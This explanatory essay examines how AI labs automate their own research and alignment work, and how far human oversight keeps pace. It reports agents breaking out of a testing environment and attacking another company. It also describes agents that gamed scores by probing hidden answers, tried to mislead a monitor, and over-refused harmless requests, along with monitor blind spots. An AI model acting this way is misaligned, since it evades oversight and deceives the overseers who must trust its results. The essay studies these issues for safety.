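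### Fewer corrections at Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to work out what the figure implies. His reasoning resembles Amdahl's law. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, she could finish only twice as many projects. If she produces eight times as much code, she must be writing at least four times as much for each project. Some of the extra code may be useful, such as tests she never had time for, but a reviewer has at least four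 times as much code to read per project. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Anthropic expected human review to become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with Claude, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it already has. A Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

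Anthropic also found that its staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

Engineers may correct Claude less often because it makes fewer mistakes, which would be good news, or because they have stopped checking its work. Suppose 20 out of 100 sessions contain a fault. An attentive engineer corrects 18 of them, and the success rate is 82%. If she gets distracted and corrects only five, and the judge misses the faults she missed, the rate rises to 95% although Claude has not improved.

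Claude probably improved a lot, because it also improved on a test that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But engineers may also have become less attentive. Anthropic could check this by counting the faults found later in work that nobody had corrected.

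### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed more systematic figures on how much research and development AI does, how well people can oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes its six levels, from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part. At the levels between AL0 and AL4, it assists and then collaborates. At AL4, it does most of a task from a high-level request and a person only supervises. At AL5, no person is involved.

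In the earlier example, a researcher wants to know whether a new training method reduces false answers. She is collaborating with Claude if she plans the experiment and works through the scoring script with it, but Claude leads if she only types one request in the evening and reads a one-page report the next morning.

To build its index, Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

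In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, and did none fully autonomously.

Two Claude models may miss the same things. For example, if one researcher talks another out of a bad experiment over lunch, the records might omit the conversation, and both models would miss that a person made the important decision. Anthropic could check for this by asking people to grade a random sample of their own tasks. Still, if the company used the same method for both months, grading errors are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

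Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation infers a lot from an index with a short history, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

The index also doesn't measure how closely people supervise the work, so a researcher who checks the overnight report carefully and one who approves it unread would both be at AL4.

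### How many actions a person sees

Anthropic's second measure concerns software that monitors its agents. One system examines actions before they take effect and can block or change them. Another examines transcripts, the records of what agents did, afterwards. IT之家 gives these figures:

| | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions analysed in August 2026 | more than 1 billion |
| Actions blocked before they took effect | about 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000 |
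| Transcripts flagged afterwards for another look | about 100,000 a week |
| Flagged transcripts passed to a person | about 50 a week |

The first system blocked more than 20,000 actions in a month, and a person saw about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system flagged. If a transcript takes half an hour to read, reading 50 a week takes 25 hours, and reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or 1,250 people working full time. People at Anthropic also see other work by agents, including code changes that need their approval and results they asked for. But for most of what the agents do, people are on the loop at best, and they depend on software to choose what they see.

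Choosing the 50 most worrying transcripts is sensible if the software ranks them well, but the number of blocked actions doesn't show whether it does. A low number could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely notices. To find out which, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor blocked.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not check whether the research is correct. The agent whose scoring script discarded long answers did nothing dangerous, so there would be no reason to include its transcript among the 50.

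### OpenAI's agents and the people directing them

According to *Research acceleration* (September 2026), one of two reports OpenAI has published on its own research, agents did less total work than people in the research organisation until June. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one worked by a person.

If a researcher spends two hours a day checking agents' work, she has about 39 minutes for each agent-workday. The heaviest users probably have much less. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. However, an agent can spend much of its time waiting for a program to finish or repeating something that failed, so an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of human work.

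OpenAI announced in the same report that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

These interventions are some of the better evidence that researchers were still paying attention, because someone usually has to follow the work to know that it needs redirecting. However, the evidence covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged to have succeeded or failed, because OpenAI left out those where the classifier was uncertain. Researchers may be less able to intervene usefully in tasks whose outcome is unclear.

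The second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 18 November. It found that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from an earlier figure of 23%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers chose which tasks to delegate. They presumably keep many of the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rate for all their work would be lower. Agents that finish fewer than half of their tasks would still need a person to read their work.

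The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). So the agents are better at some of the watching than at some of the building, the reverse of Bainbridge's power plants, where the machine ran the process and the operator watched. This arrangement may suit people better, because building keeps them in practice and they are bad at staying alert while watching. But a researcher who no longer watches training runs may lose her sense of what a normal one looks like, which she needs to notice when the agent has missed something.

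According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. That small share is weak evidence that people do the planning, because plans are short. An agent that writes 10,000 lines of code and one sentence recommending the next experiment may influence the research more through that sentence than through the code.

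The evidence that people can still stop the work is firmer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But by then the agents had already left a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported.

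### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The company's index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

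The 88% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures, because it is a share of code changes, while Anthropic's index covers research tasks of all kinds. "Steering" could also mean anything from one sentence of instructions to a full day of work, so a person might have steered a change without understanding it. The other 12% is easier to interpret, because nobody steered those changes while AI was making them, although people may have reviewed some afterwards.

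A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant only that AI helps to build new models, which could be true even if people still steer most of the work. His remark is harder to reconcile with the company's October finding of no significant acceleration, unless a lot changed in between. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements.

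### METR's view from inside Anthropic

All these companies measured themselves. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it was given free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

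METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
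|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

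METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would have added about 0.8 units and other factors about 0.2. METR was very uncertain about this split and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

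An outsider who saw only the released models might have missed this. Mowshowitz argues that those models' scores fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no other change in pace. Including unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR studied speed, so its estimate does not show how well anyone understood the research, but it does suggest that overseers have less time. If staff produce improvements twice as fast but take as long as before to understand each one, they must either spend twice as many hours understanding them or understand a smaller share.

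### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who thinks AI progress is already too fast, but Anthropic competes with those developers and so also benefits from withholding the information.

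The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter anyway. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

Anthropic's public and private risk reports show why outside access is useful. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement, though that statement was not false.

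The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. An outsider was therefore able to examine the work and disagree publicly with the company, but could not publish enough for the public to decide who was right.

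### Asking staff how much AI helps

Companies also ask their employees how much faster AI makes them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Respondents had to imagine how long the same projects would have taken without AI, and some had hardly worked without it for months. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

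METR had already found serious problems with an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

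Even a perfect survey would not show how much faster research as a whole is going. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both this estimate and the fourfold figure. Redwood guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies they would have to work about 40 times as fast. The speedup needed depends largely on how much computing power limits research, because researchers who think five times as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run.

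None of these surveys would show whether people understand their work. Someone who approves everything an agent gives her could honestly report that she is four times as productive. The company would learn more from an audit that tests people's understanding directly.

### Who chooses the next experiment

Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in "research taste and judgment", including deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. If so, people could hand almost all of the coding to AI and still control the research. But two tests suggest this advantage is shrinking.

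Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

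Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor decision, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. The company acknowledges this and uses the human choices only as a fixed baseline for comparing its models. With 129 cases, chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points either way. The improvement between models is probably real, but the judge was another Claude model and may be biased toward steps it would have chosen itself.

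The other test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), is fairer to people. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to 24 recruited experts and several models. Both designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everything, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt at each task, so it would need about 100 hours of computing to reach a result that took the best expert 230. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

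The result comes from only eight tasks. Somebody else had chosen the problems, and the experts lacked the years of knowledge that a researcher has of her own project. But the result seriously challenges the idea that people will keep control because they are better at choosing experiments. A researcher who overrules such a model may slow the research, just as hurricane forecasters in 2025 would often have done better to copy DeepMind's forecast track.

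People still have an advantage in more practical work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the six included the two models that lead its capabilities index. A model can therefore choose experiments well and still do practical work unreliably.

For oversight, the most important item on Anthropic's list is deciding which results to trust. Neither test of judgment measured this directly. Someone who is worse than a model at choosing experiments may still notice that 300 answers are missing. But she needs to know the experiment well, and she learns less about it if she neither planned nor ran it.

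### What researchers say about their own work

Staff at the companies have described this loss of contact. One Anthropic employee began to rely heavily on Claude about a year before the June report and had not written any code for about five months. Another said that people now have the ideas, and models carry them out and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. The employee who, on days when everything broke, had "no idea" what they had been doing also said that on good days, when everything was automated, it was hard to believe that "anything" they did mattered.

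The company chose which few anonymous people to quote, so their testimony cannot show how common the experience is. People can also stop writing code and still read it. A senior engineer who directed a team of people might write no code for five months and still know exactly how the system worked. But she would have learned much of this by talking to the people who wrote the code, who could explain their reasons.

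Such conversations may be getting rarer. OpenAI reports that attendance at several teams' office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments, fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it. An Anthropic employee recalled that asking a colleague for help with a script used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". The employee found Claude faster, but described each request to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

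Most of these questions were probably dull, and the experts who no longer have to answer them have more time for other work. But those experts also learned from the questions what everyone else was doing and what kept going wrong. If 20 researchers asked about the same strange error in one week, someone would realise that the shared software had a fault. Perhaps nobody will notice the fault if agents each work around the error separately.

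### Counting what people miss

Chan and colleagues want companies to track automation and oversight together. Their proposed metrics include how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing power instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. Oversight may be keeping up if researchers use the time they save on coding to do more checking, but it probably isn't if they start more experiments instead.

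The companies have begun to publish some of this. OpenAI's November report has sections on how researchers spend their time and on how agent use compares with labour costs, but none of its main sections is about oversight. Anthropic's monitoring figures do concern oversight, but they are counts of what the monitors caught. The most informative metric on human understanding would be the defect count that Chan and colleagues propose, grouped by level of oversight. If work that people had checked closely had as many defects as work they had hardly looked at, the checking would be close to nominal. A company could compute this from its own records, though it would have to adjust for people checking risky work more closely.

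Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like those it has published. METR's assessment suggests that such evaluators can learn things the public otherwise would not. Their usefulness will depend on whether they can publish what they find and whether anyone asks them to examine what researchers understand as well as how fast the company is moving.

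### Slowing down

Another approach is to give people more time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits on how capable their models become. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

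Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, so it is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make its models much better at research without changing their loss.

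Loss is also much easier to measure than understanding. Unless the milestones are as precise as the limits, a company under pressure could declare its understanding good enough. Comprehension audits or planted errors could produce a score, but the company would have to set the pass mark before seeing it.

Anthropic is already trying a shorter delay, which it describes as an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. Two weeks is long enough for people to run many tests of the model before it starts to change the company's code and experiments. It is probably too short to learn how the model affects the people who work with it, since METR needed eleven weeks just to study the pace of research.

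Meanwhile, the research can continue with older models. OpenAI saw something similar in August, when it restricted its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. In the following week, a set of training workloads used 59.2% less computing power for Astra, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. Such a delay gives people time to examine one new model, but they still have to understand new experiments at almost the same rate.

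## Automating alignment research

AI companies want AI to do much of their safety research too. Alignment research is the hardest part of AI research to hand over safely, because people use its results to decide which AI systems to trust, including the systems that do the research.

Suppose the overnight report with the faulty scoring script had been about safety. The agent tests whether the company's next model hides its mistakes from users, and reports that it rarely does. The company then puts that model to work, partly on testing its successor. If the script discarded the model's most deceptive answers, the company is relying on a tester it should not trust. A hidden error in most research leads to a worse product, but in alignment research it can also weaken the checks that would have caught later errors.

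### The plan and the team behind it

The plan to automate alignment research goes back to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they expected one to be very hard to find. They therefore proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and that was aligned well enough to be trusted with it. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work.

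OpenAI's 2022 post "Our approach to alignment research" proposes that AI systems do more of the alignment research while humans review it. This plan depends on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". The post gives little evidence for that belief, but it acknowledges that the plan might fail because the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous to use unless they are aligned first.

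OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a project to carry out the plan. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and solve the core problem within four years. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded it amid resignations. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Schulman and Wu had also left, according to Fortune (2024).

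After the team ended, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both left OpenAI, worked on an experiment at Anthropic that tried out part of the team's plan in April 2026. Fortune reported that OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though for AI research in general, not alignment specifically.

### Nine agents and one score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the human's place and trains a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked whether AI agents could find better ways to do this training.

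In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weak model labelled a set of examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learned from those labels. If the strong model merely copies its teacher's mistakes, it ends up no better than the teacher. The researchers measured how far a method avoided this:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

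The "best possible score" is what the strong student model scores when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 23% of that 20-point gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 97%.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97%. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent per hour.

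The comparison is biased towards the agents. The two people were adapting known methods, and even at eight hours a day each they would have worked only 112 hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Results on two new sets of problems are a better measure of those methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

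The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it is one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the researchers may never have tested the 97% method on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the 78% method badly. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data at hand, which would explain the result just as well.

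The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing a single prediction, submitting everything again and seeing whether the score went up. When the researchers patched the system, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

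The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. They could still follow the agents' ideas, and understanding and checking those ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. This gives some support to OpenAI's 2022 claim, but only on a problem Anthropic chose because it was "unusually well-suited to automation".

People also gave each agent a different vague starting point, such as looking at the model's internal workings. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) called proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", though people also designed the score and caught the cheating. Anthropic's next experiment tested whether agents need human directions.

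### Ten known failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model.

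1. Four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote up the methods they found.
2. Each of the five agents chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards.
3. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and checked for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
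4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five public tests of the same fault. For each test, the researchers calculated the share *c* of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean:

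score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The scoring kept an agent from winning by doing well on only one test. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 10% of the distance on three tests scores 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero. This mattered because methods developed on one test did not always work on others. When the researchers let agents work on a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 71% of the distance on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2% of the distance on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

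The researchers also tested the methods in ways the agents could not practise for. One test used Petri, a tool in which an AI model talks to the trained model and tries to provoke the fault. An AI judge then grades the result.

| Check | Result for the agents' best methods |
|---|---|
| Tests the agents worked on | Closed 26% to 96% of the distance to a perfect score |
| A further test that the agents never saw | Better than the untrained model for all ten faults |
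| Petri conversations | Better for almost every fault and length of conversation |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Still better than the untrained models |
| General ability | Passed, though all ten models became worse at following instructions |

The last row needs a closer look, even though the researchers say they largely preserved the models' abilities. For five faults, the score for following detailed instructions fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check used only 200 questions and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, as Chen and colleagues say in an appendix.

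For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance and six people's methods closed 20% on average, but Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The people couldn't test and revise their methods, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human method both improved the score and passed the ability check, a problem that a single trial run might have revealed. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

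The test of human directions was fairer. The researchers started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made them explore more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts.

This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting points helped a lot. Perhaps the survey of published research now provided those starting points. If so, the agents no longer needed a researcher to choose an idea for them, but they still depended on human ideas, since people wrote most of that research. People had also picked the faults, chosen the tests and banned the shortcuts. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should keep doing that work and refine the methods the agents find.

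After each run, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the agents' records for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and none involved a method that the researchers reported as a winner. In 26 cases the agent trained the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten it copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans, with some cases involving more than one of these. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to mention it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

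The last part of the experiment came closest to the original plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so the score was no longer an independent check. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

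### How honest research could mislead

As far as anyone could tell, the agents in these experiments were not secretly working against the researchers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even so. Its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

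1. Before a company uses a new AI system, it needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the system is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to release the system and see what it does. Researchers have to run substitute tests and judge what the results mean, and people's judgment about such questions is systematically flawed.
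3. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI agents did it.
4. Errors in the agents' research will be harder to find than errors in human research.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. In this case, the company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds them.

The company could then have an assessment that has passed careful human review and is still catastrophically wrong.

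Neither experiment was designed to test step 2, because both used problems with a clear score. But somebody still had to judge whether the score measured the right thing, and the August results suggest how hard that is. In the deception run, the agents' best score on the public tests was 82%. Petri rates deception from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The untrained model got 7.5 and the method the researchers selected got about 5.7, only 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well, at 5.4, and one from the bottom made the model more deceptive, although its score on the public tests had gone up. For prompt injection, the two measures agreed much better. A researcher who had only the public tests could not have known that they were a worse guide for deception than for prompt injection.

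Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for step 4, the most distinctive part of the argument. One is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones people don't notice. In the August experiment, the pressure came from a score but had a similar effect. When agents worked on ten faults at once in a larger model, the submission with the highest score, 48, had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests. The best acceptable submission scored 22. The researchers had expected this problem and added a check for it, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the check, they would have chosen the model that scored 48 and believed they had done more than twice as well as they had.

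Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The April experiment supports this, since nobody had predicted the agents' tricks, although the researchers easily understood them once they found them. More worryingly, some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside to expose shortcuts. Only a test on a completely different dataset would have shown that the agents had not solved the real problem.

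So far there is little sign of arguments that people cannot evaluate. Wen and colleagues could follow all the ideas in the April experiment, though they found a few strange. In the August experiment, the agents mostly refined published methods, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used a single known technique. However, their methods became more complicated during each run. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with future systems, whose safety might depend on concepts that people don't have, and neither experiment could test that possibility.

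The last reason is correlated evidence, and it would apply even if every piece of research were correct. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming. Ten research papers are each twice as likely to give a reassuring result if it isn't, and all ten are reassuring. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose that they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The risk is then:

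0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

That is about fifty times as high, although nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

Both experiments offer reasons to expect such correlations. The April agents settled on a few approaches when people did not push them toward different ones. In August Opus 4.8 did the research, approved it and looked for cheating, while another Claude model both conducted and judged the Petri conversations. But human researchers think alike too. The best human idea for reducing deception and the agents' best method used the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people's errors are correlated and argue that agents' errors will be more so. That seems likely when all the agents are copies of one model, but nobody has measured the difference.

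The experiments are therefore some evidence that agents make errors people don't expect, but they don't show that the agents' research is less reliable than human research after equally careful review.

### The case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts many of these difficulties but thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer can evaluate an agent's experiment by reading the code and running it again. She can also check whether the agent has been honest and competent on other tasks where she knew the right answer. She usually relies on both when she reviews a colleague's work, because she has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right.

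Evidence about the process matters most when the work itself is hard to judge. Researchers usually get it by training an agent on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the results to predict how it will behave on problems that people can't check. By that standard, the April agents' attempts to extract hidden answers are a reason to trust them less where no one can catch them.

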